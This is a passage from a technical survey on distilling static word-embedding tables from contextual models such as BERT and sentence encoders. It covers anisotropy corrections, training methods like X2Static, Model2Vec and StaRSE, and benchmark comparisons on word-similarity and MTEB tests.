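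| GloVe | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.296 | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 accounts for 99.6 percent of the average cosine similarity. The largest coordinate in that model's last layer has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions, though they are more commonly called outlier dimensions. Without the top five coordinates, anisotropy is at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers.

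The influence of BERT's largest coordinate grows with depth. When that coordinate is removed, r² falls from 0.894 at layer 1 to 0.514 at layer 3, 0.343 at layer 6 and 0.046 at layer 11. This may be one reason BERT's low layers did best when Bommasani and colleagues scored uncorrected vectors.

These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how far the predicted word probabilities shifted. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the probabilities, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The cosine uses the raw value of every coordinate, but a model can give a large coordinate a small weight in its next computation.

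The outlier dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position is above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. This is a problem for GPT-2 vectors of isolated words, because a word without a sentence is in first position unless a marker precedes it.

### Four corrections

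Each of these procedures takes a set of vectors with d coordinates and reduces the influence of the largest ones.

- Mean subtraction: average all the vectors to get μ, then replace each vector v with v − μ.
- Standardization: for each coordinate i, compute the mean μ(i) and the standard deviation σ(i) over all vectors, then replace v(i) with (v(i) − μ(i)) / σ(i).
- All-but-the-top: subtract the mean, find the principal components p(1), p(2) and so on (the perpendicular directions along which the centred vectors vary most), and remove the first D of them. The result is v − μ − Σ (p(j) · (v − μ)) p(j), where the sum runs from j = 1 to D.
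- Rank comparison: within each vector, replace every coordinate with its rank among the d coordinates, then use the Spearman correlation between two vectors instead of their cosine.

Standardization gives an outlier dimension the same spread as the others. Ranking the coordinates within each vector also limits the outlier's influence, but needs no corpus statistics. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have the ranks (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), which have a correlation of 0.5. With 768 coordinates, a single outlier would have little effect on the correlation.

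Mu and Viswanath (2017) developed the third method for static tables in *All-but-the-Top*. They recommend a D of about d/100, which is seven or eight components for BERT-base. The method removes the strongest directions, whereas dimension reduction normally discards the weakest. They found that the strongest directions in word2vec and GloVe largely encode word frequency. Removing two components from GloVe raised its SimLex-999 score from 0.408 to 0.450 and its Rare Words score from 0.464 to 0.520, but lowered its RG-65 score from 0.770 to 0.744. Their printed formula projects the original vector instead of the centred one, which adds a constant back to every row. The centred version above is safer for transformer vectors with a large mean.

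### Why averaging leaves the shared part in place

Pooling might seem to make such corrections unnecessary, but it smooths out only what differs between sentences. Write a hidden state as m + w + e, where m is common to every occurrence in the layer, w is particular to the word and e to the sentence. The mean over n sentences is

m + w + (1/n) Σ e(s)

The last term shrinks as n grows, while m stays exactly as it was. Pooling even makes different words look more alike, because the sentence-specific parts had been pulling their vectors in different directions. If M is the squared length of m, the expected cosine between two words is roughly

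M / (M + between-word variance + within-word variance / n)

In the invented late layer from the previous section, the between-word variance is 1 and the within-word variance is 10. If M is 2, two random occurrences have an expected cosine of 2/13, or 0.15, while two vectors each pooled over 500 sentences have an expected cosine of 2/3.02, or 0.66. Averaging raises the expected cosine here, which counts against the suggestion by Bommasani and colleagues that averaging may counteract anisotropy. It does reduce the part of an outlier dimension that varies with a word's position or the punctuation around it.

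If the means, deviations and components are fixed, the first three corrections give the same table whether they are applied before or after pooling. But the table can change depending on whether those values are computed from individual occurrences or from pooled rows. A coordinate that changes greatly between sentences but hardly differs between words has a large standard deviation across occurrences and a small one across pooled rows. Standardizing with the deviation across occurrences almost eliminates the coordinate's influence, while using the deviation across pooled rows gives it as much weight as any other coordinate.

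### Scores before and after correction

Timkey and van Schijndel applied all four corrections to vectors pooled over 200 to 500 sentences per word, and averaged the scores on RG-65, WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500. Standardization worked best, raising the average in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. After standardization, late layers did at least as well as middle ones. Sampling noise can explain little of the decline they saw before correction, because they used so many sentences per word.

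Mean subtraction helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary too much for a constant shift to neutralise them. After all-but-the-top, the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still scored poorly. Rank comparison improved every layer, though often by less than standardization.

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, found a similar pattern with 50 to 200 sentences per word. Their XLNet results show how much a correction can change the ranking of layers. Each figure averages eleven scores from similarity and analogy tests.

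| XLNet layer | Uncorrected | Standardized | All-but-the-top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| 8 | 0.561 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| 12 | 0.458 | 0.651 | 0.556 |

Without correction, layer 4 scores best of all thirteen layers and layer 12 scores worst, but after standardization layer 12 scores best. The effect is smaller in BERT. On SimLex-999, standardization raises the score of BERT's last layer from 0.488 to 0.530, and all-but-the-top raises it to 0.560. The first layer's score falls slightly, from 0.462 to 0.444 with standardization and to 0.450 with all-but-the-top.

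The two studies disagree about RoBERTa. Sajjad and colleagues found that standardization hurt its last two layers, and suggest that the coordinates there vary so little that dividing by their standard deviations amplifies noise. Applying standardization and all-but-the-top in succession was best or close to best in every layer they tested. Rescaling each coordinate to the range 0 to 1 made scores worse, presumably because it makes all the coordinates positive, so the vectors again share a direction.

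So a low cosine score for a late layer is weak evidence that the layer lacks information about word meaning. Late layers may still be somewhat worse for other reasons. The final layer was never the best even with Tikhomirova and Wulff's linear models, which can learn a separate weight for each coordinate.

### Is anisotropy inherent, and does it do harm?

Researchers first attributed anisotropy to rare tokens, which training tends to push in one common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on character- and byte-based models, which rare tokens should affect much less. All of them had at least one clearly anisotropic layer. So did speech transformers and most image transformers, but most convolutional image models, which don't use attention, did not.

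Godey and colleagues link the effect to sharp attention, which concentrates on a few positions. When they added the same large vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention sharpened. In BERT models saved at different stages of training, the vectors that determine attention weights drifted along shared directions as attention sharpened. But attention does not make anisotropy inevitable, since two of the image transformers, ViT and MiT, had little or none.

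Unrelated sentences can also have very similar vectors in a model without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier positions. For ten unrelated sentences, the final summaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 when each sentence was represented by the mean of the model's outputs.

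Recent large decoders are also strongly anisotropic. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured 21 of them, with up to 14 billion parameters, on text in ten languages. The average cosine similarity between random tokens generally exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers and, unlike in GPT-2, dropped sharply in the last two layers in most model families. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* found a different pattern in Llama models, where similarity peaks suddenly at the second layer, stays stable in the middle layers and rises towards the end. Letting a small Llama model attend to tokens on both sides raised the similarity in every layer, although the researchers had expected a reduction.

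Holmström and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to explain 98 percent of the variance at the layer where each model's languages overlap most.

| Model | Mean cosine | Coordinates | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 4,096 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2,048 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 4,096 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 2,048 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 4,096 | 3,477 |

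OPT and Qwen3 have the same mean cosine for different reasons. In OPT, the vectors share a large constant part and otherwise vary in thousands of directions, so subtracting the mean should remove most of the distortion. In Qwen3, two directions still dominate after centring, so a table distilled from such a layer probably also needs standardization or all-but-the-top. Each of these directions may combine many coordinates, so the figures do not show whether single outlier dimensions are responsible, as they were in the 2019 models.

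The dominant directions don't always carry the information a task needs. In many layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the largest BLOOM model, a classifier given only the dominant directions identified a sentence's language no better than chance, but with only the remaining directions it was right 96 to 99 percent of the time.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how opinion has shifted on whether anisotropy is a defect. Researchers first treated it as a defect because it distorts comparisons between vectors. Researchers later pointed out that vectors which form clusters cannot also spread evenly in all directions, and that a few dominant directions may help a model to generalise. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 evaluation in which correcting anisotropy brought no statistically significant gain on practical language tasks.

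The results of Holmström and colleagues suggest that anisotropy does a model little harm. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are among the most anisotropic models in the comparison, yet after training on a task in English, they did best on the same task in other languages. The evidence that anisotropy harms cosine comparisons is much stronger. Distilled tables are particularly vulnerable because users usually compare their rows by cosine and have no later layers to reweight the coordinates.

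## Training a static table from a contextual teacher

One can also train a static table from scratch, rather than average each word's hidden states, by fitting its rows to a signal from the contextual model, which serves as the teacher. This requires a training run, but a word's row does not have to resemble the teacher's hidden states for that word, which contain outlier dimensions and traces of position.

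### X2Static: a contextual model inside CBOW

*Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (Gupta and Jaggi, 2021) introduces X2Static, where X stands for the teacher, as in BERT2Static. The method builds on CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and more directly on Sent2Vec, a variant that averages over the whole sentence. Such an average mostly ignores word order. With single words only, "the tenants sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenants" have the same average.

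X2Static takes the average over a teacher's hidden states instead:

c(S) = (1/|S|) Σ h(x, S)

Here |S| is the number of words in sentence S, the sum runs over those words, and h(x, S) is the teacher's last-layer hidden state at word x. For each word w in the sentence, training then maximises

log σ(row(w) · c(S)) + Σ log σ(−row(n) · c(S))

where the sum runs over ten random words n. This is word2vec's negative sampling with one change. The context vectors come from the teacher and stay fixed, so the rows are all there is to learn.

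Given the sentence "the tenants filed a suit", the program runs BERT once and averages the last-layer states of the five words. It moves the row for "suit" towards that average and the rows of ten random words away from it, then does the same for the other words in the sentence. The step for "suit" is proportional to 1 − σ(row(w) · c(S)), where row(w) is the row for "suit" and c(S) is the average, so the row hardly moves if this dot product is already large.

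A short calculation gives the value that each dot product approaches. Let p(w | S) be the probability of w in a context like S, q(w) its probability among the random words, and k the number of random words per true one. The objective is highest when

row(w) · c(S) = log [ p(w | S) / (k q(w)) ]

Suppose "suit" is 40 times as probable in a courtroom sentence as among the random words. With k = 10, the best dot product is log 4, or 1.39. In a sentence where "suit" is no more probable than among the random words, the best dot product is log 0.1, or −2.30. A table can only approximate these values, because it uses the same row for "suit" in every sentence.

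The row for "suit" therefore encodes the kinds of sentences that contain the word, as represented by BERT. In pooling, the row is instead taken directly from what BERT computes at "suit".

The separation is incomplete because X2Static leaves the word in the teacher's input. In a five-word sentence, a fifth of the context vector is the word's own hidden state, and the other four states also depend on the word through attention. Gupta and Jaggi accept that masking the word would give better training pairs, but this would require running the teacher once per word instead of once per sentence.

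Gupta and Jaggi also tried giving the teacher a whole paragraph at a time. The context vector still averages only the states within one sentence, but those states can now include information from the surrounding sentences. This variant also takes less compute, because one run of the teacher covers several sentences. It did slightly better overall than the sentence variant, but they tuned neither and don't claim to know which is better.

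Averaging over the sentence has a particular advantage with a left-to-right teacher. In "The suit alleges fraud", GPT-2's state at "suit" contains no information about the words that follow, so a vector pooled from such states lacks it too. X2Static's context vector includes that information because it also averages the states at "alleges" and "fraud". This may be one reason why X2Static's average gain over pooling on word similarity was larger for GPT-2 than for BERT or RoBERTa. Another may be that Gupta and Jaggi did not correct the pooled vectors for outlier dimensions, which severely distort GPT-2's cosines.

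### Training time and the effect of more text

Gupta and Jaggi trained their table in one pass through English Wikipedia, about 54 million sentences and 1.28 billion words. The table held at most 750,000 words and included only those that occurred at least ten times in the corpus. Training on one V100 GPU took 15 to 18 hours with a 12-layer teacher and 35 to 38 hours with a 24-layer one.

Pooling on the same machine took about three days for 12-layer models and five for 24-layer ones, and produced vectors for only the 2,005 words in the similarity tests. The software probably accounts for much of this difference, since pooling can also be done with one run per sentence if the program adds each hidden state to a running total for its word.

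Pooling and training differ more fundamentally in how much they gain from additional text. Gupta and Jaggi built both kinds of table from increasing portions of Wikipedia and scored them on SimLex-999 and Rare Words. The pooled tables' scores levelled off, while the trained tables either already scored clearly higher or were still improving much faster.

Pooling eventually gains little from more text because a pooled vector hardly changes once the noise from individual sentences has averaged out. On SimLex-999, pooled BERT-base vectors scored 0.522 with all of Wikipedia, barely more than the 0.513 that Bommasani and colleagues got with a million sentences. A trained row starts with no information and changes a little with each occurrence of its word, so a single pass may leave it undertrained, especially if the word is rare. Gupta and Jaggi expect further gains from larger corpora, but their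 curves stop at Wikipedia.

### BERT inside skip-gram

Wang, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Using Dynamic Embeddings to Improve Static Embeddings*, replaced skip-gram's input vector for the middle word with BERT's last-layer state for that word. A learned linear map reduces this state from 768 numbers to 300, and the model uses the result to predict the neighbouring words. The output vectors are the only table left, so they become the embedding.

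Their example is a sentence about a river whose "banks are well covered with trees". When "banks" is the middle word, the method trains the row for "covered" using a BERT vector that reflects the riverside sense. Ordinary skip-gram would use a vector that mixes the riverside and financial senses. The method thus resolves the ambiguity of a word's neighbours, but the word's own senses still share a row.

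Skip-gram normally drops many occurrences of very frequent words such as "the", which carry little information about their neighbours. Dropping them here would damage BERT's input sentences, so Wang and colleagues kept the sentences whole and weighted the neighbours instead. The weights depend on the dot product between each neighbour's row and the middle word's vector, and training uses the weighted sum of the rows. In a development test on WordSim-353, this raised the score from 0.658 to 0.663.

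The choice of teacher mattered more. With five million training sentences, the WordSim-353 score was 0.698 with BERT as the teacher, 0.671 with ELMo, an older contextual model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention, and 0.627 with GPT-2. GPT-2 is the only one of the three that can't use the text to the right of the middle word, where half of the neighbours in the training objective are. X2Static avoids this limitation by averaging over the sentence.

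In the final table, trained on 57 million Wikipedia sentences, the words closest to "while" are "whilst", "whereas", "although", "conversely", "though" and "meanwhile". In the same list from a plain skip-gram table, "whilst" is followed by "recuperating", "pursuing" and "preparing", which tend to come after "while" in a sentence but can't replace it.

### Counting BERT's predictions in GloVe

*SemGloVe* (Gan, Teng and colleagues, 2020) keeps GloVe's training method but changes the counts it uses. GloVe's counts give more weight to closer words. For example, a neighbour four words away adds 1/4. *SemGloVe* replaces this weighting in two ways, both using BERT-large.

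One version uses attention weights to choose the neighbours of w. For each of the ten words within five positions of w, it sums the weights over all layers and heads (the parallel attention steps within a layer), then keeps the five words with the highest sums. Each neighbour adds its sum divided by the largest of the five, so the strongest neighbour adds 1.

The other version takes the ten tokens that BERT scores highest for the position of w. Each adds its score, divided by the highest score, to the counts for w, even if the token never occurs in the text. For "the tenants filed a suit", BERT might predict "complaint" and "petition", and for "she wore a grey suit", it might predict "dress" and "coat". All four would add to the counts for "suit".

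| Word pair | Ordinary GloVe count | Attention | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat / cats | 33 | 86 | 34,800 |
| man / woman | 1,480 | 2,570 | 125,000 |
| himself / oneself | 0 | 0 | 44,200 |
| meanwhile / meantime | 0 | 0 | 27,200 |

"Himself" and "oneself" mean nearly the same but hardly ever occur within five words of each other. Ordinary GloVe can capture their similarity only through shared neighbours, while the prediction version counts the pair directly. Its counts reflect how readily one word could replace another. This suits tests of similarity, but opposites can also replace each other, so "man" and "woman", for example, have a huge count.

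Gan and colleagues averaged scores over WordSim-353, its similarity and relatedness portions, and SimLex-999. Ordinary GloVe scored 0.497, the attention version 0.525 and the prediction version 0.663. The gains over ordinary GloVe are 5.6 and 33.4 percent in relative terms, though the authors call them absolute.

Most of the prediction version's larger gain comes from which words BERT predicts. When Gan and colleagues kept the predicted words but weighted them by rank, as GloVe weights words by distance, the average fell only to 0.647. In the attention version, the weights matter more than the selection, since the same five neighbours with GloVe's own counts scored 0.489, slightly below ordinary GloVe. The prediction version also did reasonably well with an eighth of the corpus, presumably because each occurrence supplies ten relevant words instead of whatever is nearby.

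### Model2Vec: encoding a vocabulary in half a minute

Most recent tables come from sentence encoders, which are transformers with extra training that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. Unlike earlier tables, they are meant to replace the encoder. A program averages the rows of all the words in a text and uses the result instead of the encoder's own vector, which takes more computation. Developers therefore judge these tables mainly on MTEB, which scores them out of 100 on 56 English datasets for tasks such as classification, clustering, search and rating how similar two sentences are.

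Stephan Tulkens and Thomas van Dongen, who publish as Minish, released Model2Vec in October 2024. Minish's *Model2Vec Introduction blogpost* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Run each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the encoder's vocabulary through the encoder by itself, and store the output.
2. Reduce the stored vectors to fewer dimensions, for instance 256, by keeping their strongest principal components (PCA).
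3. Lengthen the rows of rare tokens relative to those of common ones.

The process requires no corpus and takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Without a corpus there are no word counts, so the third step relies on Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency falls steadily with its rank. Tokenizer vocabularies are roughly in order of frequency, so a token's position can serve as its rank. The weight grows with the logarithm of the rank, so the 10,000th token gets four times the weight of the tenth.

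Minish tested the second and third steps separately, with BGE-base as the encoder. The word similarity column averages several tests, also on a scale up to 100.

| Encoder | PCA | Frequency weighting | MTEB | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | no | no | 38.4 | 49.0 |
| BGE-base | yes | no | 41.5 | 49.2 |
| BGE-base | no | yes | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| BGE-base | yes | yes | 45.3 | 49.2 |
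| BERT | no | no | 34.8 | 26.7 |

Together, PCA and weighting add almost seven points on MTEB and practically nothing on word similarity. Weighting doesn't affect word similarity because it changes only the lengths of rows, which cosine ignores. Longer rows do contribute more to the average that represents a sentence. PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean, which should also matter more for sentences, because averaging rows reduces their differences but keeps the part they share.

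BERT again does badly with isolated words, while BGE-base does much better. A short prompt might improve Model2Vec's rows further, as it helped BGE-large, a bigger model of the same family, in Ranjan's tests.

Minish's *POTION* (2024) adds a training stage. The teacher encodes about a million web texts, and training adjusts the table so that the average of a text's rows points in the same direction as the teacher's vector for that text. A second round of PCA follows, and then a weight based on real frequencies:

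weight(w) = 0.001 / (0.001 + p(w))

where p(w) is the token's share of the corpus. A token that makes up 5 percent of the text keeps 2 percent of its length, and one that occurs once in a million tokens keeps 99.9 percent.

Minish's current results page lists MTEB scores of 48.0 for the untrained table, 51.1 for the trained table with the same vocabulary, and 52.1 for a trained table with a larger vocabulary. GloVe scores 45.8, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder, scores 55.9. These scores are not comparable with the 2024 averages, which are lower for the same tables. With a simple classifier on top, a Model2Vec table processed 17,925 texts per second with an average accuracy of 78.0 percent, while BGE-base processed 118 per second with an average accuracy of 82.8 percent.

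### Sentence-level PCA and distilled similarities

Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, start with word vectors averaged across sentences instead of encoding each word alone. They take the 150,000 most frequent words in a web corpus and average each word's last-layer states from GTE-base, another sentence encoder, over 100 sentences. The resulting table scores 44.2 on MTEB, and two further steps raise the score to 52.0.

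The first is PCA on sentences. Ordinary PCA on a table counts each word once, so "the" matters no more than a word that hardly anyone uses. Wada and colleagues instead average the rows of each of 100,000 sentences and compute the principal components of those averages. They discard the seven strongest, following Mu and Viswanath's rule, and keep the next 256. The program can apply this to the rows in advance, because for any linear map A and mean μ

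(1/n) Σ A(row(w) − μ) = A((1/n) Σ row(w) − μ)

so transforming the words and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then transforming. The score rises to 49.9. Keeping the seven strongest components gives 48.8, and PCA on words gives 48.1.

At least one of the discarded components mainly encodes style. Wada and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between the first component and human ratings of how formal 960 emails were. Many sentences can be told apart by how informal they are, but informality has little to do with their meaning.

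The second step is distillation. For each sentence i in a batch of 128, the teacher's cosines with the other sentences become a probability distribution:

P(j | i) = exp(cos(i, j) / 0.05) / Σ exp(cos(i, k) / 0.05)

where the sum runs over every other sentence k in the batch. The table gives a distribution Q(j | i) in the same way, from averages of its rows, and training minimises

−(1/128) Σ P(j | i) log Q(j | i)

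over all pairs of different sentences. Dividing by 0.05 makes small differences count. If the teacher's cosine is 0.8 with one sentence and 0.7 with another, the first gets 7.4 times the probability.

The table only has to reproduce the teacher's similarities, so it can have 256 coordinates where the teacher has 768. Minish's training stage compares the vectors themselves, so the final PCA has to come afterwards, which can undo part of the benefit. Without the PCA step, however, distillation raises the score only from 44.2 to 44.4.

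Training also produces the kind of weighting that Model2Vec applies by formula. The vectors for articles, prepositions and numerals become shorter relative to those for nouns and names. Unlike the formula, this learned weighting can reflect what a word contributes to a sentence as well as how common it is.

To build tables covering two languages, Wada and colleagues start from a multilingual encoder and replace distillation with contrastive training on translations. This training raises the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation relative to the other translations in the batch. Discarding the strongest components matters far more for these bilingual tables, because those components largely encode which language a word belongs to. Before any training, discarding them raises the score for finding English–German translations from 49.6 to 93.8.

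The following scores come from their English evaluation. FastText is a static table built much like word2vec, but it also uses pieces of words. The Model2Vec entry is Minish's larger trained table.

| Model | MTEB average | Search | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 43.1 | 22.2 | 62.8 |
| Model2Vec | 51.3 | 32.1 | 74.2 |
| Wada and colleagues, 512 coordinates | 52.4 | 32.0 | 75.6 |
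| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (encoder) | 56.3 | 42.0 | 78.9 |
| GTE-base (encoder) | 64.1 | 54.1 | 82.0 |

The table scores within seven points of its teacher, GTE-base, at rating sentence similarity but 22 points behind it in search. On one sentence similarity dataset, the table took 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, while GTE-base took 52.7 seconds. A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee a better table, since GTE-large scores higher than GTE-base but produces a table that scores slightly lower.

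### StaRSE: starting from input embeddings

*StaRSE* (Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues, 2026) builds a Russian static table without using hidden states. It starts with the input embeddings of ruBERT-base, a Russian BERT, for 120,138 tokens. It then reduces them to 512 dimensions using PCA without the strongest components, and weights them by frequency.

They chose this starting point after comparing several on a Russian sentence similarity test. Input embeddings scored 0.768, averaged contextual vectors 0.733 and the vectors of isolated tokens 0.648. But the first score used PCA on words and the second used PCA on sentences. With PCA on sentences, input embeddings scored 0.737, almost the same as the contextual vectors, so the comparison is weak evidence against averaging. Minish had found the opposite for isolated tokens, with BGE-base's outputs scoring much higher than its input embeddings.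 The choice of teacher probably explains the difference, since ruBERT-base, like BERT, was not trained as a sentence encoder.

Training then uses pairs of texts. Most pairs are neighbouring web-page sentences that share enough words, and the rest are either paraphrases or search queries with matching passages. Training raises the cosine similarity between the two texts in each pair relative to other pairings in the batch.

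A final stage compresses the table. It keeps only the sign of each coordinate, plus one length per token:

row(w) = length(w) × signs(w) / √512

At four bytes per number, the full table would take up 246 megabytes, while the compressed package takes up about 12 megabytes (11.3 mebibytes). Training continues with every similarity computed from the compressed rows, so the rows adapt to the loss of precision. This gives a score of 51.2 on RuMTEB, the Russian counterpart of MTEB, compared with 49.3 when the table is compressed only after training. Removing the lengths lowers the score to 42.7, which again shows how much averages depend on them.

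The next-best static table in the comparison, a multilingual one from Minish, scores 43.2. A very small contextual encoder scores 53.8 but takes 1.43 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 0.08 for StaRSE. The best large encoder scores 74.2. Malashenko and colleagues note that StaRSE's score of 51.2 is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the settings of the last stage by their RuMTEB scores. In search, StaRSE also scores lower than BM25, a long-established word-matching formula (39.1 versus 46.5).

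All of these tables are tuned for sentence meaning, which can differ from what word similarity tests measure. In Minish's 2024 results, a trained table scored higher on MTEB than an untrained table with a whole-word vocabulary (50.0 to 46.7), but lower on word similarity (50.8 to 58.0). Vocabulary explains part of the lower word similarity score, because the trained table has to assemble many words from pieces.

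### What each table keeps from its teacher

| Table | What the teacher supplies | What the text supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled vectors | Hidden states at the word | Sentences for the teacher to process |
| X2Static | An average state for each sentence | Which words occur in the sentence |
| Wang and colleagues (skip-gram) | The state at each middle word | Which words occur near it |
| SemGloVe | Predicted words or attention weights | Occurrences to count over |
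| Model2Vec, untrained | Output for each token alone | Nothing |
| Model2Vec, trained | The same, then vectors of whole texts | Texts for the teacher to encode |
| Wada and colleagues (English) | Hidden states, then similarities between sentences | Sentences to pool over and compare |
| StaRSE | Input embeddings | Pairs of related texts |

These differences determine whether one can compare a row directly with the teacher's vectors. X2Static trains rows to match averages of the teacher's last-layer states, so the two remain compatible, which Gupta and Jaggi count as an advantage for studying the teacher. SemGloVe's rows have their own coordinate system, so comparing them directly with the teacher's vectors would be meaningless.

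If a pooled table beats GloVe, the information that helped was present in the teacher's hidden states at the word, whereas an X2Static or SemGloVe table may do so mainly because the teacher represented the surrounding sentence well during training. The finished table contains only fixed vectors, but some of what they encode comes from the teacher's use of context.

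## Scores on word similarity tests

The first papers on distillation found that tables made from BERT agree better with human similarity ratings than word2vec and GloVe do. A larger comparison from 2022 found the reverse on most tests. The results differ mainly because the papers used older tables of different quality and chose their best results in different ways. When both kinds of table are made from similar text and reasonably tuned, vectors pooled from BERT score about as well overall as the older kind, and tables trained against BERT score higher.

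### The early comparisons

Bommasani and colleagues compared pooled vectors with the published 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors that most people used at the time. In the table below, the two rows with a named layer use 500,000 sentences in total. The rows after them use 100,000 sentences and whichever layer scored best on each test.

| Vectors | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
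|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| word2vec | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| BERT-base, layer 1 | 0.721 | 0.704 | 0.502 | 0.355 |
| BERT-large, layer 6 | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.512 | 0.406 |
| BERT-base | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.501 | 0.349 |
| BERT-large | 0.775 | 0.718 | 0.504 | 0.369 |
| DistilBERT | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.508 | 0.321 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.510 | 0.421 |
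| RoBERTa, 24 layers | 0.709 | 0.656 | 0.496 | 0.380 |
| XLNet, 12 layers | 0.624 | 0.663 | 0.519 | 0.404 |
| XLNet, 24 layers | 0.652 | 0.702 | 0.550 | 0.455 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 0.516 | 0.640 | 0.455 | 0.313 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.451 | 0.306 |

Layer 6 of BERT-large scores higher than word2vec on all four tests, by 0.04 to 0.07. GloVe is a much weaker baseline, and every model in the table scores higher than it on the last three tests. With 100,000 sentences, all nine models score higher than word2vec on SimLex-999, but only five do on SimVerb-3500, five on WordSim-353 and four on RG-65. BERT-large is the only one that scores higher on all four.

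DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT-base, scores higher than BERT-base on three of the four tests. RoBERTa was designed to improve on BERT, but its pooled vectors are not reliably better. The smaller RoBERTa scores best at layer 0, before any attention step, on every test. Its lead over word2vec on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 therefore comes from its input embeddings, which it learned by training on whole sentences, rather than from anything it computes about the sentences used for pooling.

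A year earlier, Ethayarajh had tested tables that used the first principal component of a word's vectors instead of their mean. The comparison also included ELMo.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | Rare Words | WordSim-353 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.127 | 0.339 | 0.216 |
| fastText | 0.239 | 0.176 | 0.432 | 0.239 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.276 | 0.148 | 0.317 | 0.167 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.208 | 0.394 | 0.200 |
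| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.012 |

BERT scores highest on SimLex-999 and Rare Words, while fastText scores highest on WordSim-353 and MEN, which mostly measure relatedness. All the scores are strangely low.

### Forty-four static models against BERT

In 2022, five computational linguists published a comparison in which they put much more effort into the static models. They trained 44 static models on the same 3.9 billion tokens of British web pages and Wikipedia. The models covered ten methods, including skip-gram, CBOW, fastText, GloVe and several older techniques based on counting. One of these older techniques needs no training, because a word's vector is a list of its pointwise mutual information with each of 10,000 common words, with negative values replaced by zero. The researchers also varied the context, using two or ten words on each side, whole documents, or only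 words with a direct grammatical link.

The BERT word vectors were made in the usual way, by averaging BERT-large's vectors for each word over at most ten sentences of 4 to 21 tokens and summing the vectors of subwords. This gave three tables of word vectors, one from the first four layers, one from the last four and one from the last layer alone.

They then scored all the embeddings on 25 datasets covering similarity, relatedness, picking synonyms, sorting words into categories, and analogies. A BERT table came first on only four: SimLex-999 and three analogy sets, where the difference was not significant. The best static model led on the rest, sometimes by as much as 20 points out of 100. No static model was best on every dataset, but skip-gram and fastText with narrow or grammatical contexts did best on average. The plain table of mutual information was also competitive.

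A badly made table of BERT embeddings can't explain this result, because the table built from the last four layers scored 0.55 on SimLex-999 and 0.40 on SimVerb-3500, close to the 0.52 and 0.43 that Bommasani and colleagues had reached with a million sentences. The 2022 team concluded that earlier papers had compared BERT with poor static models.

### The same text for both sides

Gupta and Jaggi provide the best check on that conclusion, because they trained skip-gram, CBOW and Sent2Vec on the same Wikipedia text they used to distill BERT-base. They gave these models 768 dimensions to match BERT and tuned them extensively. The GloVe and fastText rows are for published 300-dimensional embeddings. GloVe was trained on about 650 times as much text, and fastText on about 12 times as much.

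| Vectors | RG-65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | Rare Words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.644 | 0.579 | 0.376 | 0.263 | 0.461 | 0.465 |
| fastText | 0.767 | 0.596 | 0.416 | 0.327 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| CBOW | 0.835 | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.263 | 0.404 | 0.482 |
| Skip-gram | 0.826 | 0.714 | 0.406 | 0.272 | 0.485 | 0.541 |
| Sent2Vec | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.503 | 0.330 | 0.425 | 0.556 |
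| Pooled BERT, layer 3 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.520 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.543 |
| Pooled BERT, best layer per test | 0.745 | 0.701 | 0.522 | 0.415 | 0.458 | 0.568 |
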